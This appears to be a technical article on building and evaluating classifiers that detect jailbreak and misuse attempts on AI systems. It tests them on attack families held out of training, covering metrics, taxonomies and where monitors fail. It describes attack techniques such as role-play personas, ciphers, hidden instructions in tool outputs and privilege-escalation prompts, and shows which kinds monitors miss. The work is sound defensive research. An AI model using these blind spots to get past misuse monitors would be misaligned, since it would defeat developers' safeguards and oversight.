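# Training misuse monitors on known attack families and testing them on unseen ones

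## What a misuse monitor does and which choice has to be made

A misuse monitor is a classifier that flags attempts to get harmful help from an AI system, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Developers also train the AI model itself to refuse such requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of asking that get past the refusals. The monitor is a separate safeguard. Its builders collect and label known attacks and harmless inputs, then train the classifier to tell them apart. New kinds of attack keep appearing, so the builders have to decide whether to train on every kind they already have or hold some back to test how well the monitor detects kinds it wasn't trained on.

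### Where a monitor sits

A monitor can read the user's prompt, the model's response, or the model's activations, which are the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. A prompt monitor can stop a request before the model answers, but it sees only the request. A response monitor sees the answer, which may look innocent without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic found that attackers exploited this split. The team replaced a prompt monitor and a response monitor with one classifier that reads the response together with the prompt. Human testers had found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the old pair, and they found 2 in 226,000 against the replacement. That is about half the rate, though a count of two makes the estimate rough.

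Activation monitors, usually called probes, need little extra compute because they use activations the model has already computed. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) attached a probe with about 350,000 trainable parameters to Beam, a large language model. The probe produces a harm score after every token (a word or piece of a word) and raises an alarm at the first token whose score passes a set level. They compared it with a text monitor, in which a second language model, Kimi K3, read the conversation, and set both monitors to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. In long sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and the text monitor caught 72.7%. This result doesn't show that monitoring activations is better than monitoring text in general, because the probe had trained on about a million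 labelled passages, while Kimi K3 worked from a written policy. On short, isolated requests, Kimi K3 and two other text monitors separated harmful from harmless better than the probe did at low false-alarm rates.

When a monitor raises an alarm, the developer can block the answer, steer the model towards a safer one, or pass the exchange to a stronger check. In one of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues built, a classifier that used little compute screened all the traffic and sent about a tenth of it to a classifier that used more.

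### From a score to an alarm

Most monitors give each input *x* a score *s(x)*, often between 0 and 1, with higher scores for more suspicious inputs. The monitor raises an alarm if *s(x) > τ*, where *τ* is the threshold. Lowering *τ* catches more attacks but also flags more harmless inputs.

Take an invented monitor whose builders know eight kinds of attack and have trained it on all eight. They test it on 800 fresh attacks, 100 of each kind, and on 10,000 fresh harmless inputs. At their chosen threshold the counts are:

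| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacks | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Harmless inputs | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is the share of attacks that the monitor flags, here 720/800, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, here 100/10,000, or 1%.

A monitor with a false-positive rate of 1% can still raise mostly false alarms, because the rate is a share of harmless inputs, not of alarms. In the test, 720 of 820 alarms were genuine because the builders included so many attacks. If real traffic held one attack for every 10,000 harmless inputs, the same monitor would raise about 110 false alarms for each attack it caught. Developers therefore try hard to keep the false-positive rate low. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) gave errors on ordinary harmless traffic ten times the weight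 of missed attacks when they chose thresholds for probes on Google's Gemini model. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their earlier systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

Researchers often report a different number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input, with ties counting as half:

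AUROC = Pr(*S*⁺ > *S*⁻) + ½ Pr(*S*⁺ = *S*⁻)

where *S*⁺ is the score of the attack and *S*⁻ the score of the harmless input. The 800 attacks and 10,000 harmless inputs in the example form 8 million pairs. If the attack has the higher score in 7.84 million of them and there are no ties, the AUROC is 0.98. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. Some work reports the distance from perfection instead: Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, define a probe's error as 1 − AUROC.

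AUROC involves no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing monitors but risky as a guide to how one will perform in use. Suppose another monitor scores 600 of the 10,000 harmless inputs above every attack and the other 9,400 below every attack. Its AUROC is 0.94. But if the operator can tolerate false alarms on only 5% of harmless inputs, or 500, the threshold has to sit among those top 600 scores, above all the attacks, and the monitor catches no attacks.

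Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a probe that predicted, with an AUROC of 0.92, whether an AI agent would carry out an instruction planted in the output of one of its tools. At a threshold fixed in advance for a 5% false-alarm rate, the probe detected none of the 38 tasks in which the agent obeyed the planted instruction at least once. Gao ran each task ten times and counted false alarms per task, which is a demanding standard because a 5% chance of a false alarm on each run becomes 40% over ten independent runs. The 38 tasks were also two fewer than the minimum Gao had set beforehand. Still, nobody could have predicted from the AUROC alone that the probe would detect none of them.

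### Attack families

An attack family is a group of attacks that share a technique. Four examples give the idea:

- In role-play, the user asks the model to speak as a character who follows no rules, and puts the request to the character.
- With a cipher or encoding, the user rewrites the request so that its ordinary words no longer appear, for instance by shifting every letter thirteen places along the alphabet.
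- A hidden instruction sits inside an e-mail, a web page or a tool's output that the model reads in the course of some other task.
- In gradual escalation, the conversation opens with innocent questions and reaches the harmful one by small steps.

An attack family is defined by how someone asks, regardless of what they ask for. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a commercial monitor at the security company Sangfor, makes the same distinction between jailbreaks that are new in form and harms that are new in content. For example, a plainly worded request for help with illegal gambling uses no new technique, but it may be new to a monitor whose builders never thought of gambling. A monitor can fail on either kind of novelty, and good results on unfamiliar techniques don't guarantee good results on unfamiliar harms.

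The technique is also not harmful in itself, since novelists ask for role-play and puzzle fans write in ciphers. Wu and Wei's test data therefore puts a harmful request and a nearly identical harmless one in the same wrapper, drawn from 257 public jailbreak templates and four encodings. A monitor that only recognised the wrapper would do no better than chance at telling the two requests apart.

### Two decisions and three quantities

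Builders of a misuse monitor have to decide which attack families to train the released monitor on and what evidence to gather about attacks it has never seen. They can make these decisions separately by training more than one monitor. Since a family can't test how a monitor handles novel attacks once that monitor has trained on it, builders can train test copies that each leave out one family and measure how each copy does on the missing family. They can then release a monitor trained on every family.

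The 90% in the table is the detection rate on new examples from attack families the monitor was trained on. Testing on a random fifth of the data, held out from training, measures only this rate, because every family still appears in the training data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) therefore compares ordinary cross-validation with tests that leave out a whole dataset.

To measure detection of left-out families, suppose the builders of the invented monitor train eight test copies, each on seven families, and test each copy on the 100 attacks from the family it lacks. This is a leave-one-family-out test. Together the copies flag 560 of the 800 attacks, or 70%, at the same false-positive rate of 1%. The 20-point drop from 90% appears to result from the attack families being unfamiliar.

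The builders most want to know the monitor's detection of future families, which is the share of attacks it will flag after release when someone invents a new technique. They have no counts for these attacks, so they can only estimate the share from the families they have.

Published results show why one of these figures cannot substitute for another. Kramár and colleagues trained on short, direct requests for help with cyberattacks and held out two kinds of attack that disguised requests of this type. The probe they selected missed 8.58% of the direct requests. It missed only 2.41% of requests wrapped in public jailbreaks, so the unfamiliar disguise seems to have made the attacks easier to detect. But it missed 42.46% of requests that Gemini had rewritten as narratives. An unseen technique can therefore be easier or much harder to detect than a familiar one, and an average over several unseen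 techniques can hide these differences.

Other studies fall at both ends of that range. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), a detector called AdvGuard caught an average of 99.98% of attacks across four families left out of training, with no false positives. However, it targeted only attempts to extract the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model, and the four families may have had a lot in common. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) tested specialised commercial monitors and found that some that recognised known jailbreak patterns caught almost no attacks written in a simple encoding. They infer that these products had learned surface patterns from their training data. That is plausible, but they did not retrain the products with and without the encoding, so the result cannot isolate the effect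 of leaving a family out.

Future families also differ from left-out ones because the people who invent them can respond to the monitor. Alfano and colleagues replayed an automated attacker's successful attacks on Beam and estimated that their probe would cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but the attacker had received no feedback from the probe. An attacker who can see which attempts trigger an alarm has a better chance, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not greatly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

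### The case for each side

The argument for training on every known family is that it better protects users and the public. If the builders know a technique, attackers can know it too, and many techniques can be copied from public collections. Withholding a family from the released monitor's training weakens protection against an attack already in circulation. If the withheld family behaved like the average left-out family in the invented example, the monitor would miss 30 of every 100 such attacks instead of 10. Commercial practice is to train on known threats. Ming and colleagues describe a system that retrains Sangfor's monitor on each new threat within 16 to 24 hours, and they report that it dealt with 14 of 15 new threat scenarios in two months without engineers taking over. Their results are good evidence that training on a threat improves detection of that threat, but they don't show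 how well the monitor would detect a new threat before anyone had collected examples of it.

Builders have reason to keep a family back because attackers have an incentive to use new techniques. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) points out that defenders can identify and block familiar strategies more easily, which gives malicious users reason to prefer novel ones. (It proposes anomaly detection, which flags whatever departs from normal use, as a remedy.) On this view, the 90% in the table applies to the attacks that a determined adversary is least likely to use. If the builders keep one family out of both training and tuning and use it only in a final test, they can measure directly how the released monitor handles a technique it has not seen, at the threshold it will use in practice. They can't do this if they train on every family. Few dispute that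 some such evidence is needed. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that safeguards which suffice at release may stop sufficing as new jailbreaks develop, and tells developers to plan regular reassessments. It is less clear how much evidence is enough. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work at all.

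A single sealed family is weak evidence, though. Kramár and colleagues would have concluded that their probe misses about 2% of unfamiliar attacks if they had sealed only the public jailbreaks, and about 42% if they had sealed only the narratives. Test copies provide an estimate for every family without affecting users, but the estimates describe the copies, not the monitor that goes into service. Their accuracy therefore depends largely on how closely a copy trained on seven families matches a release trained on eight. The release has been trained on one more technique, which may help it catch the next, so 70% could be too low. It could also be too high, because the attackers behind the test families were not trying to beat this particular monitor.

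## Grouping attacks into families

The 70% detection rate for left-out families in the invented example depends on how the builders divided their attacks into eight families. Suppose one family contains prompts that tell the model it is a superior AI, and another contains prompts that tell it that it has been jailbroken. A test copy trained without one of these families still trains on the other, so it might catch 95 of the 100 attacks in the family left out. If the builders left out both together, a copy might catch only 55 of the 100 attacks in each. The total number caught would fall from 560 to 480, and the detection rate from 70% to 60%, with the same attacks and the same training method. Families this similar are siblings, meaning that training on one greatly helps the monitor detect the other.

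### Four ways to draw the groups

Builders can sort one collection of attacks in at least four ways, and a left-out test answers a different question for each.

| Grouping | Example of a group | Question that a left-out test answers |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Prompts that claim to switch on a developer mode | Does the monitor catch a new variation on a known idea? |
| Underlying tactic | All prompts that claim special privileges | Does it catch an attack that works on a new principle? |
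| Type of harm | Requests for help with malware | Does it catch known techniques used for a new purpose? |
| Source dataset | Everything in one public collection | Does it cope with prompts that other people gathered and formatted? |

A taxonomy with several levels lets builders test a monitor on both unseen techniques and unseen tactics. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) sorts jailbreaks by how they work into seven families: impersonation and fiction, privilege escalation, persuasion, cognitive overload, encoding and obfuscation, conflicting goals, and data poisoning (here, corrupting the conversation with false premises or gradual escalation). Each family contains several techniques, and some techniques have variants. Builders can leave a single technique, such as role-play, out of training to test the monitor on a variation of a known tactic, or leave out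 the whole impersonation family to test it on a new one.

The taxonomy draws on earlier taxonomies and on 1,364 conversations in which 48 students tried to jailbreak Minerva-7B, a language model trained on Italian and English. The students had nine tasks, such as eliciting gender bias or extracting a hidden word, so a researcher could also sort the conversations by goal. Giarrusso and colleagues note that many deployed safeguards rely on categories of harm. These categories help little against attacks spread over several messages, because the early messages can steer the model without mentioning anything harmful.

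Real attacks often belong to more than one family. The counts for the seven families add up to 2,296, far more than the number of conversations. To leave out impersonation completely, builders would have to remove all 696 conversations that use it, including those that combine it with other families. That is 51% of the data, so some of any drop in detection would come from having fewer training examples.

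Grouping by source addresses a different problem, the formatting and style particular to each dataset. Of the 17 datasets that *When Benchmarks Lie* left out in turn, six held only attacks and five held only harmless prompts. A monitor could classify every prompt from these eleven datasets correctly just by recognising its source. But leaving out one dataset doesn't remove a technique from training if another dataset also contains it, which may be why accuracy fell further when the researchers left out whole categories of attack.

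### Crossing technique with request

If builders apply all eight techniques to the same 100 requests, a copy of the monitor trained without role-play attacks has still been trained on every request in them, once for each of the other seven techniques. It can then catch the role-play attacks by recognising the requests.

A defence can recognise many attacks from the harmful request alone, without training on the jailbreak technique. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words. It rejected an average of 96.44% of attacks when trained only on plain harmful requests, which use no jailbreak technique. Adding human-written and computer-optimised jailbreaks to the training data raised this by only 0.14 percentage points, to 96.58%. This is encouraging if the defence learned what harmful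 requests have in common, but it could also have got this result by memorising particular requests if the test reused them.

To tell these explanations apart, builders need to divide the requests as well as the techniques. With 500 requests, for example, they can put 400 into seven techniques for training and the other 100 into the eighth for testing. They should also test the copy on those 100 requests in the seven familiar techniques and with no technique at all. If it catches the new requests in familiar techniques but misses them in the eighth, the technique is the cause. Harmless requests need the same treatment, as in Wu and Wei's paired test data, or the monitor may learn to flag the technique itself.

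The opposite mistake is to build a family around one request. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) found this in the published data for SAA, an attack that adds a suffix designed to make the model comply. The prompts varied mainly in the suffix, so a monitor's result on them might have reflected that one request. The team rebuilt the family with 850 different requests and also tested those requests without the suffix. The table gives the detection rates of MTK, a monitor that reads activations, on four language models at a target false-positive rate of 5%.

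| Language model | Original SAA, one request | 850 requests with suffix | Same requests without suffix |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2 | 11.4% | 11.2% | 93.5% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 96.9% |
| Mistral | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Vicuna | 2.6% | 1.8% | 6.7% |

On the two Llama models, the suffix made MTK miss requests it would otherwise have caught. On Vicuna, MTK missed most of the requests even without the suffix, so the suffix explains little of the failure. A reader who saw only the first two columns would have inferred the same cause for all three models. The team applied the suffixes to new requests without optimising them again, so some may no longer work as jailbreaks.

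Attacks collected from people rarely cover every combination of technique and request. In the student data, only one technique, presenting the request in a harmless-looking context such as academic research, appeared in a successful attack on all nine tasks. Attacks on one task, getting around an arbitrary restriction, succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 14% overall, so the techniques students tried on that task look stronger than they are. Builders who want every combination usually have to generate the missing ones themselves.

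### Siblings in two published tests

Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, tested a classifier on types of jailbreak it had not seen. They combined two public collections, totalling 1,483 jailbreak prompts and 13,735 ordinary ones, and trained BERT, a small language model often used to classify text, to tell them apart. With a random split, BERT missed an average of 1.7% of jailbreaks over 30 runs. They then left each of the five types with enough examples out of training, one at a time.

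| Left-out type | Parent group | Hand-labelled examples | Share missed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Character role-play | Pretending | 112 | 4% |
| Superior model | Privilege escalation | 38 | 0% |
| Sudo (administrator) mode | Privilege escalation | 22 | 0% |
| Simulated jailbreaking | Privilege escalation | 34 | 4% |
| Ethical appeal | Ethical appeal | 10 | 8% |

Three of the five types belong to privilege escalation, so when one of them was held out, BERT still trained on its two siblings. Hawkins and colleagues say this is why results on those three were near-perfect. Their taxonomy even describes "superior model" and "simulated jailbreaking" in identical words. Ethical appeal, the only type with no sibling in its parent group, had the highest miss rate, and they conclude that more distinctive strategies are harder to detect. That is plausible, but one isolated type is weak evidence for a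 general rule. Holding out all three privilege-escalation types together would have been a better test.

The type labels are also uncertain. The hand-assigned labels for all fifteen types in the taxonomy total only 272, and BERT classifiers with an accuracy above 80% labelled the rest. If a classifier failed to recognise a role-play prompt, that prompt would stay in the training data for the role-play test. The team also created variations by translating prompts into Spanish and back and by replacing words with synonyms. A variation whose label differed from the original's could end up on the other side of the split.

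The jailbreaks also shared a lot of vocabulary. Many mentioned OpenAI, ethics or guidelines, and the researchers suggest that talk about the developer's rules is a sign of a jailbreak. The researchers excluded non-English jailbreaks and strings of random characters, which would have looked less like the rest. The miss rates of 0 to 8% are therefore good evidence about new variations on English prompts that argue with the rules or assign the model a persona, but little evidence about ciphers or hidden instructions.

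Whether two attack types belong to the same family also depends on the taxonomy. Hawkins and colleagues place "superior model" under privilege escalation, whereas Giarrusso and colleagues place it under impersonation, as a variant of role-play. Prompts that tell the model to take responsibility for its own answers are classified as "pretending" in one taxonomy and "conflicting goals" in the other. Two teams could therefore both report holding out privilege escalation but have held out different prompts.

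AdvGuard did even better than BERT, averaging 99.98% over four left-out families, with a lowest result of 99.90%. The families differ in how the attacker produces queries: by repeated paraphrasing, by optimisation, with a trained AI agent, or by mutating existing prompts. But in every family, the attacker is trying to extract the system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions) and generates many related queries.

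This similarity matters because the classifier at the end of AdvGuard's pipeline takes a graph as input rather than the text of the queries. Each link in the graph shows how closely a query resembles an earlier one. An attacker who keeps rewording a question produces a growing cluster of strong links, whatever rewording method they use. Families that differ in their text can therefore produce very similar graphs.

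The harmless data made the test easier too. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* draws its single-turn harmless prompts from school maths problems, film reviews, reading-comprehension questions, general instructions and the harmless part of a jailbreak dataset. Most of these prompts are unrelated, so they tend to form few links. The researchers also split one pool of harmless prompts between training and test, so AdvGuard faced an unseen family of attacks but no unseen source of harmless prompts. Each test set held about 2,000 graphs, half of them harmless, and AdvGuard flagged none of the harmless ones. That result doesn't carry over to all harmless traffic. In the paper's other experiments, AdvGuard wrongly flagged 3.4% of queries both in a stream of maths problems and in real conversations from WildChat, where follow-up questions naturally resemble each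 other.

### Drawing the groups in practice

Builders can start from the groups in a published taxonomy, but someone still has to label the attacks. Giarrusso and colleagues asked GPT-5 to name the techniques in 91 successful jailbreaks. On average it found 22% of the top-level families that human annotators had marked, and 26% when its instructions included the taxonomy. Newer models may do better, but builders should check a sample of machine labels by hand before relying on them.

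Builders should then remove near-duplicates before splitting the data. Searching for identical text finds exact copies, and comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) finds reworded ones. An audit of this kind in *When Benchmarks Lie* found that 10.5% of prompts had exact duplicates in another dataset. All were harmless prompts, such as common instructions and email headers, so they could have made the false-positive rate look too low. Builders who want reworded copies for training should make them after the split.

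Similar names are a poor guide to whether attack families are similar. The twelve families tested by Tehabsim and colleagues include three versions of one persuasion attack, each with prompts written by a different language model. On Llama-2, MTK caught 74%, 68% and 24% of the prompts from the three versions, although the samples were small (19, 44 and 37 prompts). An average over the twelve families also counts this technique three times.

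Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, offer a way to measure similarity. They compress each prompt's activations into a list *z* of at most 32 numbers. For each known group *k*, they compute the mean *μₖ* and the covariance matrix *Σₖ*, which describes how the group spreads around its mean. The distance of a prompt from the group is:

*Sₖ* = (*z* − *μₖ*)ᵀ *Σₖ*⁻¹ (*z* − *μₖ*)

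They compare this distance with those of *nₖ* prompts from the group that they had set aside:

*pₖ* = (1 + number of set-aside prompts at least as far away) / (*nₖ* + 1)

If 4 of 99 set-aside prompts are at least as far away, *pₖ* is 5/100, or 0.05. The average of −ln *pₖ* over all the prompts in a new group measures how far that group is from group *k*, with higher averages meaning greater distance. An average near 1 suggests that the two groups are alike, because the values of *pₖ* for prompts from group *k* itself are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes their average −ln *pₖ* about 1.

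The nearest known group matters most, since a single sibling in the training data can make a left-out family familiar. Across eleven attack methods, Qian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between a method's distance from its nearest known neighbour and how often their system recognised it as new. Part of that correlation is expected, because the distance and the system's decisions both depend on the same values of *pₖ*. They also measured whether the system recognised a new method, not whether a misuse monitor caught the attack. The distance is therefore best used to find likely siblings, which builders can confirm by comparing a copy of the monitor trained without one group with a copy trained without both. If detection is much lower when both are missing, the groups are siblings.

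Builders should merge closely related attack families or always hold them out of training together. In the taxonomy by Giarrusso and colleagues, the first candidates would be claiming administrator mode and telling the model that it has been jailbroken. *When Benchmarks Lie* merged two datasets, Gandalf and Mosscap, because the attacks in both tried to extract a password protected by the same system prompt. The paper warns that a test on datasets built with similar methods will understate how much performance drops in real use. However, merging leaves fewer families to test on and removes more training data each time one is held out.

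The last check is whether a classifier can identify the source of an example. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a classifier did this with 89.1% accuracy from raw activations and 96.6% from features that a second network had extracted from them. A monitor could therefore use the source as a shortcut. If each technique comes from its own dataset, a left-out test also cannot separate the effect of an unfamiliar technique from that of unfamiliar formatting. In the same study, removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the datasets lowered average accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 percentage points, so deleting the source signal is not a simple fix. It is better to collect each technique from several sources and to include harmless prompts in the same formats. The discussion from here on assumes that the invented monitor's eight families have passed all these checks, so its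 70% doesn't depend on hidden siblings.

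## Testing a monitor on a family it has never seen

Once builders have sorted attacks into families, they can measure how well a monitor detects a family missing from its training. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) generated 5,441 prompts to train and test a monitor for prompt injections, which are instructions planted to override those of an application's developer. The monitor made no mistakes on a random tenth of the training pool. Akhi then tested it on a set that included three types of attack absent from training: encoded instructions, instructions split into pieces, and attacks in other languages. Accuracy fell to 75.5%. Two thirds of the test prompts were attacks, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would have scored 66%, only 9.5 points lower.

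The monitor missed only attacks of the new types. In a repeat of the experiment, it caught every attack of the types it had trained on. Of the new types, it caught 88% of the split instructions but only 18% of the encoded ones. The familiar types also appeared in new wording and new documents, so new wording alone does not explain the misses.

Akhi left three attack types out of training together. Leaving out one type at a time shows how well a monitor trained on all the others detects it.

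### The procedure

Suppose there are *K* attack families, and *i* is the one to leave out.

1. Sort the harmless data by source into three groups: one for training, one for setting the threshold and one for testing.
2. Remove every attack that uses family *i*, including attacks that combine it with another technique. Train a copy of the monitor on the other *K* − 1 families and the harmless training group.
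3. Choose the copy's settings without looking at family *i*.
4. Set the threshold using only the harmless group reserved for that purpose.
5. Run the copy on family *i* and on the harmless test group, and record the share of each that raises an alarm.
6. Put family *i* back and repeat steps 2 to 5 for each of the other families.

Write *s₋ᵢ(x)* for the score that the copy trained without family *i* gives to an input *x*. If the builders can tolerate a false-positive rate of *α*, the threshold *τ₋ᵢ* is the lowest value that no more than a share *α* of the threshold-setting inputs exceed. The detection rate for family *i*, which has *nᵢ* attacks, is then:

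*dᵢ* = (number of attacks *x* in family *i* with *s₋ᵢ(x)* > *τ₋ᵢ*) / *nᵢ*

With 10,000 harmless inputs and a tolerated false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the 101st-highest score, so 100 inputs score above it if there are no ties.

The threshold has to be set using harmless data because the builders will have no examples of a new technique when they set the real monitor's threshold. If they looked at family *i* first, they could lower the threshold until the copy caught enough of it. The harmless inputs used to set the threshold also have to differ from those used to test it. Tehabsim and colleagues removed duplicates within each set and any overlap between the two. Even then, a threshold that gives a 1% false alarm rate on one harmless source may give a much higher rate on another.

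### Choosing settings without the left-out family

A monitor's builders have to choose the settings that training doesn't determine, such as which layer of the model a probe reads, how long the probe trains, or what instructions to give a language model that acts as the monitor. If they try several options and keep the one that does best on the left-out family, that family is no longer unseen.

Luck alone can make the best setting look better than it is. Suppose ten settings would each catch 52% of a family's attacks in the long run. On 100 test attacks, chance typically shifts each result by about five points, so the best of the ten would show about 60% if their errors were independent.

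Even when differences between settings are real, picking the best setting for each left-out dataset can mislead builders. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin of Zenity trained probes on activations from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, read at different points in the prompt. A probe reading the last token of the user's message caught 71% of LLMail, a left-out dataset of instructions hidden in emails, and 43% of HarmBench, a left-out dataset of harmful requests. A probe reading the last token of the whole prompt caught 29% of LLMail and 65% of HarmBench. Builders who picked the better position for each dataset would report 71% and 65%, but neither probe achieved both.

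The leave-one-out procedure comes from research on domain generalisation, the problem of training a classifier on several kinds of data, or domains, so that it works on a new kind. For example, an image classifier might be trained on photographs and sketches, then tested on cartoons. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared three ways of choosing settings on seven image datasets. The table gives the average accuracy on the left-out domain after ordinary training.

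| How the researchers chose settings | Average accuracy |
|---|---:|
| On held-back examples from the training domains | 67.0% |
| By leaving out each training domain in turn | 63.8% |
| On examples from the test domain itself | 68.9% |

Tuning on the test domain raised accuracy by about two points, even though the researchers allowed each method only 20 looks at it. They reject this way of comparing methods because a new domain comes with no examples to tune on.

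Both of the other ways are valid. Leaving out each training domain did worse on average than using held-back examples, but most of the shortfall came from one artificial dataset of coloured digits. Without that dataset, the averages are 68.7% for leaving out a domain and 69.5% for held-back examples. For a misuse monitor, using held-back examples favours settings that suit familiar attacks. Leaving out a further family favours settings that suit unfamiliar ones, but each copy then trains on two fewer families than the released monitor. It also takes more computing, because with eight families the builders need 28 copies for each setting they try, one for every pair of families.

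Goehausen and Sousa (2026) use the less demanding method in *Gate AI*, a company's evaluation of its own monitor. In each fold (one round of training and testing), they held back 15% of the training data to decide when to stop training and where to set the threshold. They never consulted the test fold during training. The leave-one-family-out test in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* also excluded the omitted family from both the training and validation data.

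### Leaving out harmless sources

A monitor can also fail on unfamiliar harmless inputs. If the harmless test inputs come from the same sources as the training inputs, the false-positive rate will look too low. Fomin's probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of e-mails from the former energy company Enron when it had been trained on other Enron e-mails, and 17.4% when it hadn't, though the two figures come from different samples of the e-mails. Unfamiliar sources don't always produce many false positives. The probe flagged only 0.4% of prompts from Dolly, a collection of everyday instructions, even though it had been trained on none of them.

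Training on a single harmless source makes false alarms more likely. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven language models, using Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, as the only harmless data. The probes then flagged 5% to 21% of Dolly, a collection with much the same purpose, as harmful.

The differences can be even larger when the format changes. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran released prompt-injection detectors on the outputs of tools that AI agents use, such as calendar entries and database records. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of e-mails, but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs from one agent benchmark and 66.9% from another. Testing it only on web pages and e-mails would not have revealed these higher false-positive rates.

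A monitor should be tested separately on harmless inputs that share the form of an attack. When Akhi added 24 encoded and split attacks to the training data, detection of attacks in new encodings rose from 23% to 96%, but the share of harmless encoded prompts that the monitor let through fell from 92% to 9%. The monitor had apparently learned to flag the encoding, because the training data contained no harmless encoded prompts. In a left-out test on ciphers, the harmless test group should therefore include messages in cipher. Training should exclude harmless cipher messages too, because otherwise the monitor will already know the cipher and may have learned to treat it as a sign that a prompt is harmless.

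### The eight left-out families

The invented monitor's 70% came from test copies with default settings. Suppose its builders repeat the test with the full procedure, choosing each copy's settings inside its fold. The eight copies then catch 605 of the 800 attacks, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Left-out family | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Detection rate | 96% | 93% | 91% | 88% | 84% | 71% | 52% | 30% |

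The unweighted mean of the eight rates is 75.6%. If tuning leaves the detection rate on familiar families at 90%, the rate on unfamiliar families is now about 14 percentage points lower.

The average depends on how the builders count. A plain mean gives every family the same weight, while a pooled figure gives every attack the same weight:

plain mean = (*d*₁ + … + *d_K*) / *K*

pooled rate = (*n*₁*d*₁ + … + *n_K* *d_K*) / (*n*₁ + … + *n_K*)

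The two agree here because each family has 100 attacks. Suppose instead that the test set held 5,000 attacks, with 1,500 each from families A, B and C and 100 each from the other five. The same copies would catch 4,200 of the 4,500 attacks in the large families and 325 of the 500 in the small ones. The pooled rate would be 4,525/5,000, or 90.5%.

Builders who saw only that figure would conclude that unfamiliar techniques are no harder to detect than familiar ones. A pooled rate is useful if the test set has the same mix of families as the attacks the monitor will face. But a family's size in a test set usually depends on how easy its attacks were to collect or generate, and attackers who invent new techniques have no reason to follow that mix. Goehausen and Sousa report both averages and treat a large gap between them as a reason to look at the separate results.

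### Leaving out whole datasets

Fomin's study is the most detailed published test of this kind for misuse monitors, though it holds out datasets rather than attack techniques. It covers 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them attacks. The attacks include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, instructions hidden in e-mails or tool outputs, and attempts to extract a password. Fomin trained a linear probe, which scores a prompt by a weighted sum of the model's activations, on all but one dataset and tested it on the remaining one. Fomin compared the results with ordinary cross-validation, in which every dataset appears in both the training and test data.

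| Language model | AUROC, ordinary cross-validation | AUROC, dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the chance that a random harmless prompt outscores a random attack rises from 0.4% under cross-validation to 8.8% when a dataset is left out of training. The test sets that come with some datasets did not reveal this rise either. They gave an AUROC of 0.997 because their prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts. Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, reached an AUROC of only 0.910 with a dataset left out.

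Part of the gap may come from how the study computes AUROC. The attack-only datasets contain no harmless prompts to compare against when one is left out, so Fomin pooled the scores from all the probes. If one probe generally scores higher than another, the pooled AUROC falls even if each probe ranks attacks above harmless prompts. In cross-validation, the probes train on similar data, so this matters less.

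Other evidence suggests that the gap is real. On five datasets that mix attacks with harmless prompts, accuracy, which involves no comparison between probes, was 12.5 points lower on average when the tested dataset was left out of training. The study may even understate the problem for the Gemma and Qwen models, because Fomin chose which layer to read in each model by its accuracy on the left-out datasets, and using the test data this way raises the test scores.

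The averages hide large differences between datasets. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, a held-out set of instructions hidden in tool outputs, but only 42.8% of HarmBench. On Qwen-3.5-2B, the probe caught none of InjecAgent. Builders therefore can't assume that results from another model show which attacks will be hard to detect on their own.

### Shortcuts and attempted repairs

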